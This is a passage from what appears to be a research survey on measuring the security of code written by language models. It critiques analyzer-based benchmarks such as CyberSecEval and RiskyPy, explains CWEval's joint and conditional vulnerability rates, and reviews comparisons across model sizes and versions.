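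The 2024 version of CodeQL had an average F1 that was 0.03 to 0.16 lower on the later code, whether the two years compared were one year apart or nine. The 2021 and 2026 versions of Infer scored higher on the later code at every gap between years, and Semgrep's score changed little at most gaps. An analyzer's score can therefore change as code changes, but these results show no general direction. They also don't isolate the effect of style, because the types of vulnerability and the size of the code changed too. The researchers ran the 2024 version of CodeQL without building the projects, which may have contributed to its lower scores.

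Analyzers with a higher F1 were not generally better at distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. Most of its findings (63%) came from one rule that flags any call to `memset`, a common C function that fills a block of memory with one value. The rule fired in 3,837 vulnerable cases and 3,932 fixed ones. A model that often used `memset` would probably get more flags from this rule whether or not its code was secure, which would raise both Semgrep's recall and its false-positive rate.

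It's unclear how well these results carry over to generated code. The study used files from large projects, while most tests of models use short programs. *code_transformed* (2025) also found measurable differences between human-written and model-written code, and the models' code tended to score as easier to maintain.

For models, the closest evidence is the Semgrep rule for `urllib` requests, which affected only DeepSeek's programs. Researchers could measure the effect of style directly by rewriting programs whose security they know in the styles of a small and a large model, without changing what the programs do, and scanning both versions. No published study seems to have done this, so the effect of style on trends with model size remains a conjecture.

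## Test sets built with the analyzer that scores them

Researchers can also use an analyzer to choose the tasks. If the same analyzer then scores the answers, a model's insecure-code rate depends partly on how closely its code resembles the code the tasks came from. Meta built CyberSecEval, a set of security tests released in December 2023, this way. CyberSecEval is a prominent source of the claim that more capable models write less secure code.

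### How CyberSecEval makes and scores its tests

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, describe an analyzer called the Insecure Code Detector. It has 189 rules covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. The rules match patterns in the code and can handle code that doesn't parse. They look for risky practices, such as calls to `strcpy`, which may or may not be exploitable in a given program. The tests use the detector twice:

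1. The detector searches a large body of open-source code for insecure lines.
2. Each line it finds becomes a test. In an autocomplete test, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure one and continues from there. In an instruct test, another language model first turns the insecure line and its surroundings into a plain-English request for similar code.
3. The detector scans the model's answer, which passes if no rule matches.

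Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the detector flagged 30% of the answers. The paper claims that more capable coding models write insecure code more often, based on a plot in which models with higher BLEU scores generally passed fewer tests. The result for CodeLlama-34b-instruct, which the paper calls the most capable coding model tested, doesn't illustrate this trend. It passed 75% of the tests, so its 25% failure rate was better than average.

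BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of an output's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference text, here the original open-source code. Bhatt and colleagues added it because a model that writes unusable code may do well on the security tests. That concern was sensible, but BLEU is a poor measure of coding ability. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) points out that code needs to work, and such scores measure only textual overlap. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022) cites several studies that found a low correlation between BLEU and correctness.

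### Why closer imitation brings more flags

In CyberSecEval, BLEU has a further problem. The original code contains the line that the detector flagged, so an answer that reproduces it exactly will fail. Suppose the original program used the first of these lines, and a model writes the second:

```
strcpy(buf, name);
snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", name);
```

The first line copies a name into a buffer without checking that it fits. The second line is better because it stops copying at the end of the buffer, if `buf` is an array. But only half of its symbols match the original, so its BLEU score is lower. A paragraph of general advice would also pass the security test, with a BLEU score near zero. BLEU and the pass rate can therefore be negatively correlated even if models that are better at programming are no more prone to writing insecure code.

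The flags themselves may be correct, since a copied `strcpy` is as risky as the original. The distortion comes from testing models only where a human programmer did something insecure. Suppose programmers copy text into a buffer at 1,000 places and use `strcpy` at 200 of them. A small model ignores the context, while a large one tends to do whatever the programmer did:

| What the programmer used | Places | Small model uses `strcpy` | Large model uses `strcpy` |
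|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 200 | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| A safe alternative | 800 | 160 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

The two models use `strcpy` equally often overall, but a test set made only from the first row would show the insecure-code rate tripling with model size.

Bhatt and colleagues speculate instead that models better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of its insecure practices, though they say this needs further investigation. The idea is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that buggy examples in the prompt did more harm to Codex's code as model size increased. In the autocomplete tests, the ten preceding lines may similarly show that the file's author was careless, and a stronger model may be better at detecting this.

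Some further results would help to separate these explanations:

- **Tasks from secure code.** Researchers could add places where programmers did the same job safely. If stronger models have learned insecure habits in general, the detector should flag them more often there too. If they mainly imitate the original, it should flag them less often, as in the second row of the table.
- **Tests of whether the code works.** If the trend disappears among working programs, unusable answers from weaker models probably caused it.
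- **Code written after the models' training.** Some of the original files may have been in the training data, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. A trend caused by memorizing those files should disappear on new code, while one caused by general habits should remain.

The paper reports none of these comparisons. It does report that the models did worse on security in the languages where they were more competent, but the tasks and rules also differ between languages, so this adds little support.

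### Was the detector equally accurate for every model?

To validate the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 model answers per language by hand, for a total of 400 if they covered all eight languages. The detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, much better than most of the analyzer results in section 4. This may be partly because the tasks came from code that the detector's rules already recognized.

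The paper breaks these figures down by language but not by model, and doesn't identify which models wrote the labeled answers. Even if the 400 answers were spread evenly, each of the seven models would have supplied only about 57, of which perhaps 20 were insecure, too few to detect a moderate difference in recall. Combined with the average flag rate of 30%, the validation figures imply that about 36% of answers were truly insecure. If two models both had that true rate, but the detector's recall was 70% for one and 88% for the other, their reported rates would be about 26% and 33%. Differences in recall between models could therefore account for a modest trend, although there is no direct evidence that they did.

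### Later versions and reruns

Later versions of CyberSecEval largely kept this part of the design. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added other kinds of tests but kept the insecure-code tests the same. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) used them on Llama 3 and reported that larger models produced more insecure code. On the instruct tests, the detector flagged 38.57% of answers from the 405-billion-parameter model and a smaller share from the 8-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence than the BLEU plot because it compares sizes within one family, but the tasks still come only from insecure code, and unusable answers still pass. According to Meta's documentation, CyberSecEval 4 still includes both kinds of insecure-code test.

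A small run from April 2026 shows the same association between BLEU and flags in newer models. The run used Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation in a public library of AI evaluations, and covered 45 of the 1,916 tasks of each kind. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | BLEU, instruct | Flagged, instruct | BLEU, autocomplete | Flagged, autocomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
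| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.4 | 22 of 45 | 31.7 | 20 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 18 of 45 | 22.8 | 19 of 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.3 | 19 of 45 | 24.8 | 19 of 45 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.3 | 19 of 45 | 21.0 | 15 of 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.1 | 15 of 45 | 19.2 | 15 of 45 |

Across the five models, the correlation between BLEU and the flag rate is about 0.9 for the instruct tests and 0.8 for the autocomplete tests. With so few models and tasks, these correlations could be due to chance, and Inspect Evals presents the run mainly as a check that its software works. GPT-5.4 and its mini version come closest to a size comparison. The larger model has one fewer flag on the instruct tests and four more on the autocomplete tests, so we can conclude almost nothing about the effect of size.

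*LLMSecCode* (2024) reran the instruct tests on the Llama 2, Llama 3, Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder families. Larger versions within a family did worse on security, as in Meta's results. Llama 2 7B Chat, the weakest model at programming in the study, did best, passing 76.5% of the tests. The researchers had predicted this pattern because the detector doesn't check whether an answer is code, and plain text can't contain an insecure line.

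Another of their results fits this explanation. Their compressed Code Llama models passed more of the security tests than the originals had in Meta's study (70.2% against 64.8% for the 13B model, and 66.6% against 62.3% for the 34B), although the researchers had expected compression to make the models perform slightly worse. They suggest that the compressed models may have produced more text and less code, but they didn't check this, and differences in settings could also be responsible.

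Selecting tasks with the same detector that scores them can't fully explain the trend in *LLMSecCode*. Models that solved more HumanEval problems also generally did worse on SecurityEval, whose prompts don't come from the detector and whose scores come from CodeQL and Bandit. But SecurityEval doesn't test whether the code works either, so unusable answers could help weak models on both test sets.

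Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, changed both the tasks and the treatment of unusable answers. They used a corrected set of 1,404 instruct prompts by Hariharan and colleagues, who had found that some of the original prompts could only be answered with insecure code and that others gave hints through names and comments. Datta and colleagues report that removing the first kind raised the share of secure answers by 10.4 percentage points and removing the second raised it by 17.7. They also had GPT-4o identify answers that were incomplete or contained ordinary text, and counted all of these as insecure.

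With these changes, OpenCoder-8B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest share of secure answers, 68.3%. The other four, with 22 to 34 billion parameters, ranged from 69.6% to 72.9%. This doesn't show that larger models are more secure, because the differences are small and the models come from five families. The new rule can also distort the trend in the opposite direction, since a weak model's broken answers now count against its security. It also penalizes a model for adding an explanation to a secure program.

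Some newer benchmarks test security by running the code instead of using a static detector. *CWEval* (2025), which Yu and colleagues used, criticizes CyberSecEval for unclear task descriptions. *SeCodePLT* (2024) considers running the code more precise than using rules or a language-model judge.

### RiskyPy and the model that chose its tasks

RiskyPy, the Python test set from earlier sections, takes its tasks from language models instead of existing code. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *RiskyPy*, wanted tasks that small models could solve but stronger models would tend to solve insecurely. They started with 298 combinations of risky activities, such as database access and running system commands, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote a task for each. The tasks could not mention security or prescribe a particular library or function. Each then had to pass two main checks:

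1. Ministral 3B, a small model, had to write a working solution, with DeepSeek as the judge. If it failed, DeepSeek simplified the task, up to three times in a row.
2. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a solution, which Bandit or Semgrep had to flag. If neither did, DeepSeek reworded the task to encourage riskier choices, again up to three times in a row.

Removing near-duplicates left 101 tasks. The first check helps when comparing model sizes, because if even small models can solve most tasks, fewer broken programs distort their insecure-code rates.

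The second check can penalize models that resemble GPT-4o-mini. Suppose the analyzers flag code from GPT-4o-mini, a closely related model, and a less similar model on 60 of 100 candidate tasks each, but not the same 60. Researchers keep only the 60 tasks on which the analyzers flagged GPT-4o-mini's code, so its rate rises from 60% to 100%. On these tasks, the analyzers flag the related model's code 55 times (92%) and the less similar model's code only 40 times (67%). The less similar model now looks much more secure, although all three had the same rate before the selection. If size affects how closely a model resembles GPT-4o-mini, the selection can create a trend with model size in either direction.

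A model can also benefit from resembling one used to build the test set. Models similar to Ministral 3B are more likely to be able to solve the tasks. In a study of methods for removing flags, a model similar to GPT-4o-mini starts with more flags and so has more room to improve. DeepSeek may also have an advantage, since it wrote the tasks and judged whether Ministral's solutions worked.

Evidence for this kind of bias exists outside code generation. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 pretrained models on examples chosen to be hard for one of them. This disproportionately lowered the scores of models built on the same base as the model used to select the examples, and the ranking changed depending on which model was used.

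In RiskyPy, the bias from the second check may be modest. GPT-4o-mini wrote at least one unflagged solution for only 28 of the 298 combinations, and four of those still reached the final set after rewording. The first check removed far more tasks, 169. Nobody has rebuilt the set with a model other than GPT-4o-mini, so the size of the bias is unknown. The bias could have contributed to DeepSeek's high flag rate on RiskyPy, but only if DeepSeek's code resembles GPT-4o-mini's more than the Qwen models' code does.

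The choice of analyzers also limits which weaknesses the test set can reveal. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may favor what Bandit and Semgrep detect. Four types of weakness account for 61% of the flags, and none of the flags are for missing permission checks. Checking one analyzer against the other helps only a little, because they share rules for the most common patterns in these tasks.

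*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* tested analyzer-guided methods on a 73-task version of RiskyPy. In all 12 comparisons, these methods significantly raised the share of programs that worked and had no flags, but the separate language-model judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

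## Measures that separate security from ability

CWEval, the 119-task benchmark that Yu and colleagues used, evaluates code by running tests instead of using static analyzers. One set of tests checks whether a generated program does its job, and another checks whether an attack on it succeeds. Because both sets run on the same program, researchers can calculate how often a model's code works and, separately, how often its working code is insecure.

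### Two kinds of test for each program

One of the 31 CWEs in the benchmark is log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log. Suppose a task asks for a function that records the messages it receives, and a model builds each entry like this:

```
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

The functional tests send ordinary messages and check the log entries. The security test sends a message that contains a line break followed by text that looks like another entry. The code copies the line break into the log, which then shows an event that never happened, so it passes the functional tests but fails the security test. A version that removes line breaks from `msg` passes both.

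Tests for other weaknesses check different outcomes. *CWEval* describes setting a time limit for inputs meant to keep a program busy, using a tool that reports memory errors while a C program runs, and checking for unwanted changes to data after an SQL injection.

The developers wrote at least two working solutions for each task: a secure one that must pass every test, and an insecure one that must fail a security test. This confirms that a secure solution exists and that the security test catches at least one insecure solution.

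Two other choices help when comparing models. The task descriptions may state that a value comes from a user, but they never mention security, so the results show what a model does without a reminder. The developers also kept the programming simple so that few failures would come from a lack of skill.

### Four measures from the same counts

CWEval's func@k is the probability that at least one of k programs for a task works, averaged over all tasks. Its func-sec@k is the probability that at least one of them both works and passes the security tests, averaged the same way. At k = 1, func@k is the share of programs that work, and func-sec@k is the joint rate.

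Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) added two more measures in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. The functionality-security gap is func@k minus func-sec@k. The conditional vulnerability rate, v in the formulas of section 2, is the share of working programs that are insecure.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks. On the first task, nine programs work, and six of those are secure. On the second, five work, and none is secure.

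```
func@1           = (9 + 5) / 20   = 70%
func-sec@1       = (6 + 0) / 20   = 30%
gap at k = 1     = 70% − 30%      = 40 points
conditional rate = (14 − 6) / 14  = 57%
```

For larger k, the calculation asks how likely a random draw of k programs is to include a passing one. If c of the n programs for a task pass, the probability is

```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, func@5 is 99.8% and func-sec@5 is 50%, because any five programs for the second task almost certainly include a working one but never a secure one. The gap at k = 5 is therefore about 50 points. It measures the share of tasks that the model can do in five attempts but can't do securely. A developer who accepts the first answer needs the gap at k = 1. The choice can decide a study's conclusion. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which uses k = 1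 and k = 50, some model families narrowed their gap significantly at only one of the two.

If every task has the same number of programs, two simple equations connect the measures at k = 1:

```
func-sec@1   = func@1 × (1 − conditional rate)
gap at k = 1 = func@1 × conditional rate
```

Both the joint rate and the gap depend on ability. If a model's conditional rate stays at 40% while func@1 rises from 50% to 90%, the joint rate rises from 30% to 54%, which looks like better security, even though the gap widens from 20 to 36 points, which looks like worse security. Only the conditional rate shows that working code is as insecure as before.

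The gap can also stay the same while security improves. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, func@1 for Google's flagship models rose from 69% to 94%, while the gap stayed near 30 points. The second equation implies that their conditional rate fell from about 45% to 30%.

The joint rate and the gap are still the right measures of what users receive. For instance, the gap at k = 1 is how often a user gets a program that would pass ordinary testing but contains a weakness, which a company would want to know when deciding how much code to review.

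A joint rate can't exceed the share of programs that work, so on very hard tasks it mostly measures ability. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 105 tasks from real Java projects. The best model's code worked at the first attempt only 16% of the time, so its joint rate could not have exceeded 16% even if all its working code had been secure.

### Joint rates that rely on analyzers

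Some joint rates measure security with analyzers instead of security tests. Secure-pass@k, as Dai and colleagues describe it, counts programs that pass all functional tests and contain no detected vulnerability. They used three analyzers to detect vulnerabilities, so a program with a weakness that all three missed counted as secure.

Wang and colleagues use nearly the same name, SecurePass@k, for a different procedure. CodeQL scans each program, and a group of language models then reviews any flags and can overrule them. On 89 flags that people had checked, this review raised precision from 44.9% to 81.7% and kept 98% of the correct flags. The 98% doesn't account for insecure programs that CodeQL missed, because the language models review only flagged programs. Because the procedures differ, two studies could report different secure-pass rates for the same code.

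Dai and colleagues also proposed a softer score, SAFE, for programs that nearly work. A flagged program scores zero. An unflagged program that passes a share p of its functional tests scores

```
(e^p − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the false-positive rate. A program that passes all its tests scores 1, one that passes 80% scores 0.71, and one that passes half scores 0.38. SAFE@k is the average score of the first k programs.

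The strict and soft scores can disagree. When Dai and colleagues applied PromSec to GPT-4o on a set of 1,201 Python tasks, secure-pass@1 fell from 4.0% to 3.5%, but SAFE@1 rose from 0.107 to 0.123. The soft score gives some credit for code that a programmer could easily finish, but it can also give credit to a program that passes half its tests because it leaves out the risky operation. It therefore separates security from ability less well than the conditional rate.

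### Stronger models solve harder tasks

The conditional rate can also mislead, because it covers only the programs that work. Suppose a stronger model attempts the two tasks from the example. It does exactly as well on the first, but nine of its ten programs for the second work instead of five, and again none is secure. Its conditional rate is 12 of 18, or 67%, compared with 57% for the weaker model. For both models, a third of the working programs for the first task and all of those for the second are insecure. The stronger model's rate is higher because a larger share of its working programs are for the second task.

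If the harder tasks had been the safer ones, the stronger model would have looked more secure instead. Researchers can't assume either result, because a task can be hard for reasons unrelated to security.

One remedy is to calculate the conditional rate for each task and then average these rates, with equal weight, over the tasks that every model solves. In the example, this gives 67% for both models. If each model writes only one program per task, researchers can compare the models on the tasks where all of them produced a working program.

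Comparing models only on the tasks they all solve is fairer but narrower. Those tasks are mostly easy, so the result doesn't show how secure the stronger model's code is on the hard tasks that only it can solve, which may be the ones people use it for. The comparison also can't include more tasks than the weakest model solves. On BaxBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B produced 12 working applications for 84 tasks, so a comparison that includes it could use at most 12 tasks.

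This affects CWEval less because its tasks are simple and researchers usually request many programs for each. Llama 3.1 8B has a func@50 of 88% and Llama 3.1 405B has 93%, so most tasks would stay in the comparison.

Small numbers also make the conditional rate for each CWE unreliable. The rate is undefined if no program works, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* warns that several CWEs in the benchmark have only one or two tasks. In the results of Cannavale and colleagues, the rate for integer overflow is 0% for GPT-4 Turbo, 100% for GPT-4o and 0% for GPT-4.1. Such a jump probably reflects how each version handled a particular task rather than a change in its general ability to avoid overflows.

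### Asking the same model for secure code

Even a perfectly measured conditional rate can't show whether insecure code is an alignment issue as Chen and colleagues defined the term for Codex. Their definition requires that the model could have written the secure version and could infer that the user wanted it.

Running the same tasks with and without an instruction to write secure code gives some evidence of whether a model can write more secure code than it does by default. Each model is compared with itself on the same tests, so differences in ability between models can't explain the change. Suppose half of the working code from both a small and a large model is insecure under the ordinary prompt. With the instruction, the small model stays at 50% and the large one drops to 20%. The large model can evidently write much more secure code than it does by default, which the equal rates under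 the ordinary prompt don't show.

*CWEval* includes a test that adds one sentence instructing the model to write secure code with no vulnerabilities. The conditional rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Prompt | func@1 | func-sec@1 | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 75.4% | 44.5% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | With instruction | 75.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
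| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 73.8% | 43.2% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | With instruction | 71.6% | 47.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary | 70.7% | 35.3% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | With instruction | 68.2% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ordinary | 71.8% | 39.6% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With instruction | 65.8% | 36.9% | 44% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote somewhat more secure code when asked, so inability doesn't explain all of their insecure code. Llama's joint rate fell entirely because some programs stopped working, while its conditional rate hardly changed. The problem was more severe when Wang and colleagues added security guidelines to their prompts, which often led to Java code that didn't compile. Comparing prompts therefore requires functional tests as much as comparing models does.

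The table shows only small differences, and the paper gives no margins of error, so these differences are weak evidence about any one model. This kind of test is also limited in two ways.

A model may be able to write secure code even if an instruction to do so has no effect. A general request for security doesn't tell the model which weakness to avoid, and a model that ignores it might still write the secure version if the prompt mentioned line breaks. Chen and colleagues also count a capability as present if a small amount of extra training brings it out, which is a stronger test than any sentence added to the prompt. The measured improvement is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

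Second, an improvement shows that the model responds when the user asks for security, but not that it could infer the user wanted security when the prompt didn't mention it. One could reply that hardly anyone wants a log that strangers can forge, so the model has little to infer. How much this limitation matters depends on how strictly one reads the second condition in the definition.

Blain and Noiseux instructed five models to follow good security practice. Across 50 prompts, the instruction lowered the share of programs that their tool judged vulnerable from 64.8% to 60.8%. The effect ranged from a 12-point drop for Mistral Large to a 2-point rise for Llama 3.3. As a different test of capability, they asked the models to review the security of 89 programs that the models had written and in which Z3 had found a fault. The models called 70 of the 89 vulnerable.

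Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it when they write code. That may be right, but the review included only vulnerable programs. A model that calls nearly all code vulnerable would have done just as well, so the test also needed secure programs.

### Correcting an analyzer's rate

Many published results consist only of analyzer flags. If researchers know how often the analyzer errs, they can try to work back to the true rate. For working programs, the reported rate is R = v × r + (1 − v) × e, where e is again the false-positive rate. Solving for v gives

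```
v = (R − e) / (r − e)
```

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

The CodeQL results for GPT-4o's Python programs in section 4 provide an example. CodeQL flagged 19.8% of the programs, with a recall of 0.34 and a false-positive rate of 0.107. The formula gives

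```
(0.198 − 0.107) / (0.34 − 0.107) = 0.39
```

This matches the 39% that reviewers found by hand because the error rates come from the same programs. The correction becomes useful, but also risky, when researchers apply those error rates to programs that nobody has checked.

Suppose another model's code is also 39% insecure, but CodeQL's recall on it is 0.50, perhaps because it uses more familiar libraries. CodeQL now flags 26% of the programs. A researcher who corrects this figure with the old recall gets

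```
(0.26 − 0.107) / (0.34 − 0.107) = 0.66
```

The two models are equally insecure, but their raw flag rates differ by 6 percentage points, and the correction increases that difference to 27. Dividing by r − e, here 0.233, multiplies any mistake in the numerator by more than four. Fiedler also found in simulations that when a judge's accuracy differed enough between two models, correcting both with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than no correction.

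This is why each model needs its own validation sample of hand-labeled programs. Edwards and colleagues likewise use shared error rates only when they can assume that the errors don't differ between groups.

Hand-labeled samples have to be large if the analyzer is poor. Suppose researchers label 200 of a model's programs, find the error rates above, and apply the correction to 1,000 further programs. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 25 percentage points. An analyzer this weak adds almost nothing to the hand labels, so if the 200 programs are a random sample, the researchers could ignore CodeQL and report the share of them that is insecure, with a margin of about 7 points.

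Fiedler's results favor another method, PPI++, which makes better use of the labels. It starts from the share of insecure programs in the labeled sample and adjusts it slightly if the analyzer flags that sample more or less often than the model's other programs. When the analyzer is poor, the adjustment is small, so the estimate depends mainly on the labels. This method, too, needs labeled programs from each model.

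The formula can give impossible values. If CodeQL flagged only 8% of a model's programs, the error rates above would give a true rate of −12%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such values can mean that the error rates come from unsuitable data.

If an analyzer finds nothing, its results can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents that handle transactions, points out that reweighting can't recover the truth when there is no signal. For example, CodeQL flagged none of the 90 programs in Blain and Noiseux's comparison.

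### Errors in tests, reviews and proofs

Replacing the analyzer with another method of judging security doesn't remove measurement error. Security tests seldom raise false alarms, since a program fails only if it behaves insecurely, but they cover only the attacks that someone thought to include. Cannavale and colleagues describe code by GPT-5.2 that cleaned up file paths before using them but failed on some attacks that encoded the path. That code would have passed a test that included only the unencoded attack.

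This kind of error can also depend on the model. If stronger models write code that blocks well-known attacks but not unusual ones, a simple test will miss a larger share of their weaknesses and exaggerate their progress. Newer models' training data may also include a public benchmark. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* acknowledges that this could inflate improvements on CWEval, though such exposure can't explain the weaknesses that persist.

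Human reviewers can consider attacks that no test includes, but they may disagree about what counts as insecure. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, two experts labeled 50 RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 66% of them. They differed mainly in strictness. One judged 20 of the programs insecure and the other judged 33, so the insecure-code rate is either 40% or 66%, depending on the expert.

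Reviewers agree more when the question is narrower. The two reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed very closely, and they only had to decide whether a program contained one particular weakness. For comparing models, a strict reviewer is no worse than a lenient one, as long as the same person labels every model's code without knowing which model wrote it.

On a sample of 50 programs, the language-model judge for RiskyPy agreed with one expert 74% of the time and with the other 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. Lunghi and colleagues reasonably conclude that its verdicts fall within the range of human disagreement. But the 50 programs came from all the models together, which is too few to show whether the judge was equally strict with each model.

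Other judges have done much worse. Dai and colleagues compared two language models with hand labels on a small sample of programs, and the published counts cover 21 insecure and 21 secure ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42 as vulnerable. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38, including one for a leak through logging, though that program contained no logging code. CodeQL flagged only 2 of the 21 insecure programs and none of the secure ones. The insecure-code rate for these programs would be 100% using Llama's labels and 5% using CodeQL's, when the true rate is 50%.

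Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check whether a program can violate a stated property. It covers only properties that someone has written as a formula, and a missing permission check is hard to express that way. Blain and Noiseux limited their study to five categories of weakness. Their tool classified 55.8% of 3,500 programs (about 1,950) as vulnerable and had a proof for 1,055 of them. It flagged the rest by matching patterns, as an ordinary analyzer does.

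A proof also depends on assumptions about the system that will run the program. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven of the programs they had judged vulnerable, and six attacks succeeded. The seventh attack, on a program that unpacked an archive unsafely, failed because their version of Python blocked it. Whether that program counts as insecure depends on which version of Python its users have.

### What a size comparison should report

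Anyone who compares insecure-code rates across model sizes should report, for each model:

- how many programs the researchers requested, and how many of those compiled, worked, and both worked and were secure, so that readers can calculate every rate themselves
- the joint rate and the conditional vulnerability rate, with the value of k for any measure that uses it
- the conditional rate on the tasks that all the models solve, and how many tasks that leaves
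- the same rates with an added instruction to write secure code
- the recall and false-positive rate of any analyzer or judge on that model's own code, measured against hand labels by people who don't know which model wrote it
- margins of error that allow for repeated attempts at the same task, because a hundred programs for one task are much weaker evidence than one program for each of a hundred tasks

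## What comparisons across sizes and versions show

Few published comparisons of model sizes or versions report all of these figures, so readers have to work out how each study's verdicts and denominator may have affected its trend. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) scanned code from eight models with CodeQL. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used language models as judges. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran the programs and had a language model judge what happened. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* and the study by Cannavale and colleagues both relied on CWEval's attack tests.

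| Study | Models compared | Verdict from | Denominator | Reported trend | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | CodeLlama 7B and 34B | CodeQL | All outputs | Larger is safer on two test sets, less safe on a third | Broken code may hide the small model's weaknesses |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | Six open models | Language-model judges | Outputs judged functional | Larger is less safe, especially with vague prompts | Unknown, as size is mixed with model family |
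| Patir and colleagues | Qwen3 and Gemma-3, four sizes each | A judge that sees the program run | All outputs | Working code increases faster than working, secure code | Hides security gains in working code |
| Cannavale and colleagues | Four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama | Attack tests | All outputs | Gap narrows for GPT and Claude, not for Llama | Small, as most tasks were already solvable |
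| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | Three versions each of seven families | Attack tests | All outputs | Gap narrows in every family | Understates gains where more code works |
| *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* | 11 pairs of flagship and compact models | Attack tests | All outputs | Compact models are sometimes less safe | Flatters compact models whose code works less often |

### CodeLlama at two sizes

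In the study by Yan and colleagues, only the comparison between the 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama isolates the effect of size. Each model wrote one Python program per task. The rates below are the share of all programs in which CodeQL found the weakness the task targeted.

| Test set | Tasks | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 1,071 | 9.8% | 6.0% |
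| SecurityEval | 121 | 19.0% | 9.9% |
| CyberSecEval | 321 | 12.8% | 17.8% |

The paper concludes that scaling generally improves security within a family, with exceptions, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one pair of models. The SecurityEval result is a difference between 23 programs and 12, and the SecCodePLT tasks are variations on only about 105 original problems. Still, broken code would usually make the smaller model look safer, so it probably doesn't explain these two results.

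The CyberSecEval result, 41 programs against 57, could be chance. When Yan and colleagues counted any weakness, not just the targeted one, the difference grew to roughly 89 against 117, which is less likely to be chance. The larger model may have imitated the insecure original code more closely (see section 6). CodeQL scored the answers here, so the reversal can't be due to Meta's detector both choosing the tasks and scoring the answers. But without functional tests, we can't tell whether the 7B model wrote more broken code. On BigCodeBench, it solves 21.9% of the tasks and the 34B model solves 29.0%.

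To test what models can do when warned, the same study had each model list five weaknesses that the task might lead to, then write the program with that list in the prompt. GPT-4o had the highest insecure-code rate of all eight models on SecCodePLT, 15.0%, but with its own warnings the rate fell to 2.6%. It also fell from 25.6% to 13.2% on SecurityEval and from 17.1% to 8.7% on CyberSecEval.

On SecCodePLT, GPT-4o correctly named and described the targeted weakness for 754 tasks. CodeQL had flagged 13.9% of its original programs for those tasks but flagged none of the new ones. This suggests that GPT-4o could have avoided many of the weaknesses in its original programs but didn't by default, though some of the new programs may not have worked.

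The two CodeLlama models gained little from the same procedure. When they named the right weakness on SecCodePLT, the 7B model described it correctly 46.7% of the time and the 34B model 67.7%. The warnings left the 7B model's overall rate at 9.8% and raised the 34B model's from 6.0% to 6.8%. In this pair, the larger model described the weaknesses more accurately but was no better at using that information.

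### Larger models and vague prompts

Wang, Zhong and colleagues wrote four prompts for each of 165 Python tasks, ranging from a clear specification like an expert engineer's to a vague request like a beginner's, with missing details and sometimes contradictions. None of the prompts mentions security. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each program worked and whether it was vulnerable. The vulnerability rate includes only programs judged to work.

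Among the open models, the researchers found only a weak relation between model size and code vulnerability when prompts were clear. Larger models tended to produce more vulnerable code when prompts were vague. The researchers suggest that more capable models may create greater risks when the prompt gives too little guidance, but warn against treating size as the cause.

That warning is well founded. The six models come from several families, and only Qwen3 appears at two sizes. The study also lists Kimi-K2 as a 32-billion-parameter model, while *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* gives its total as one trillion. The smaller number apparently covers only the parameters the model uses at one time. With only six models, plotting Kimi-K2 at its total size could change the trend considerably.

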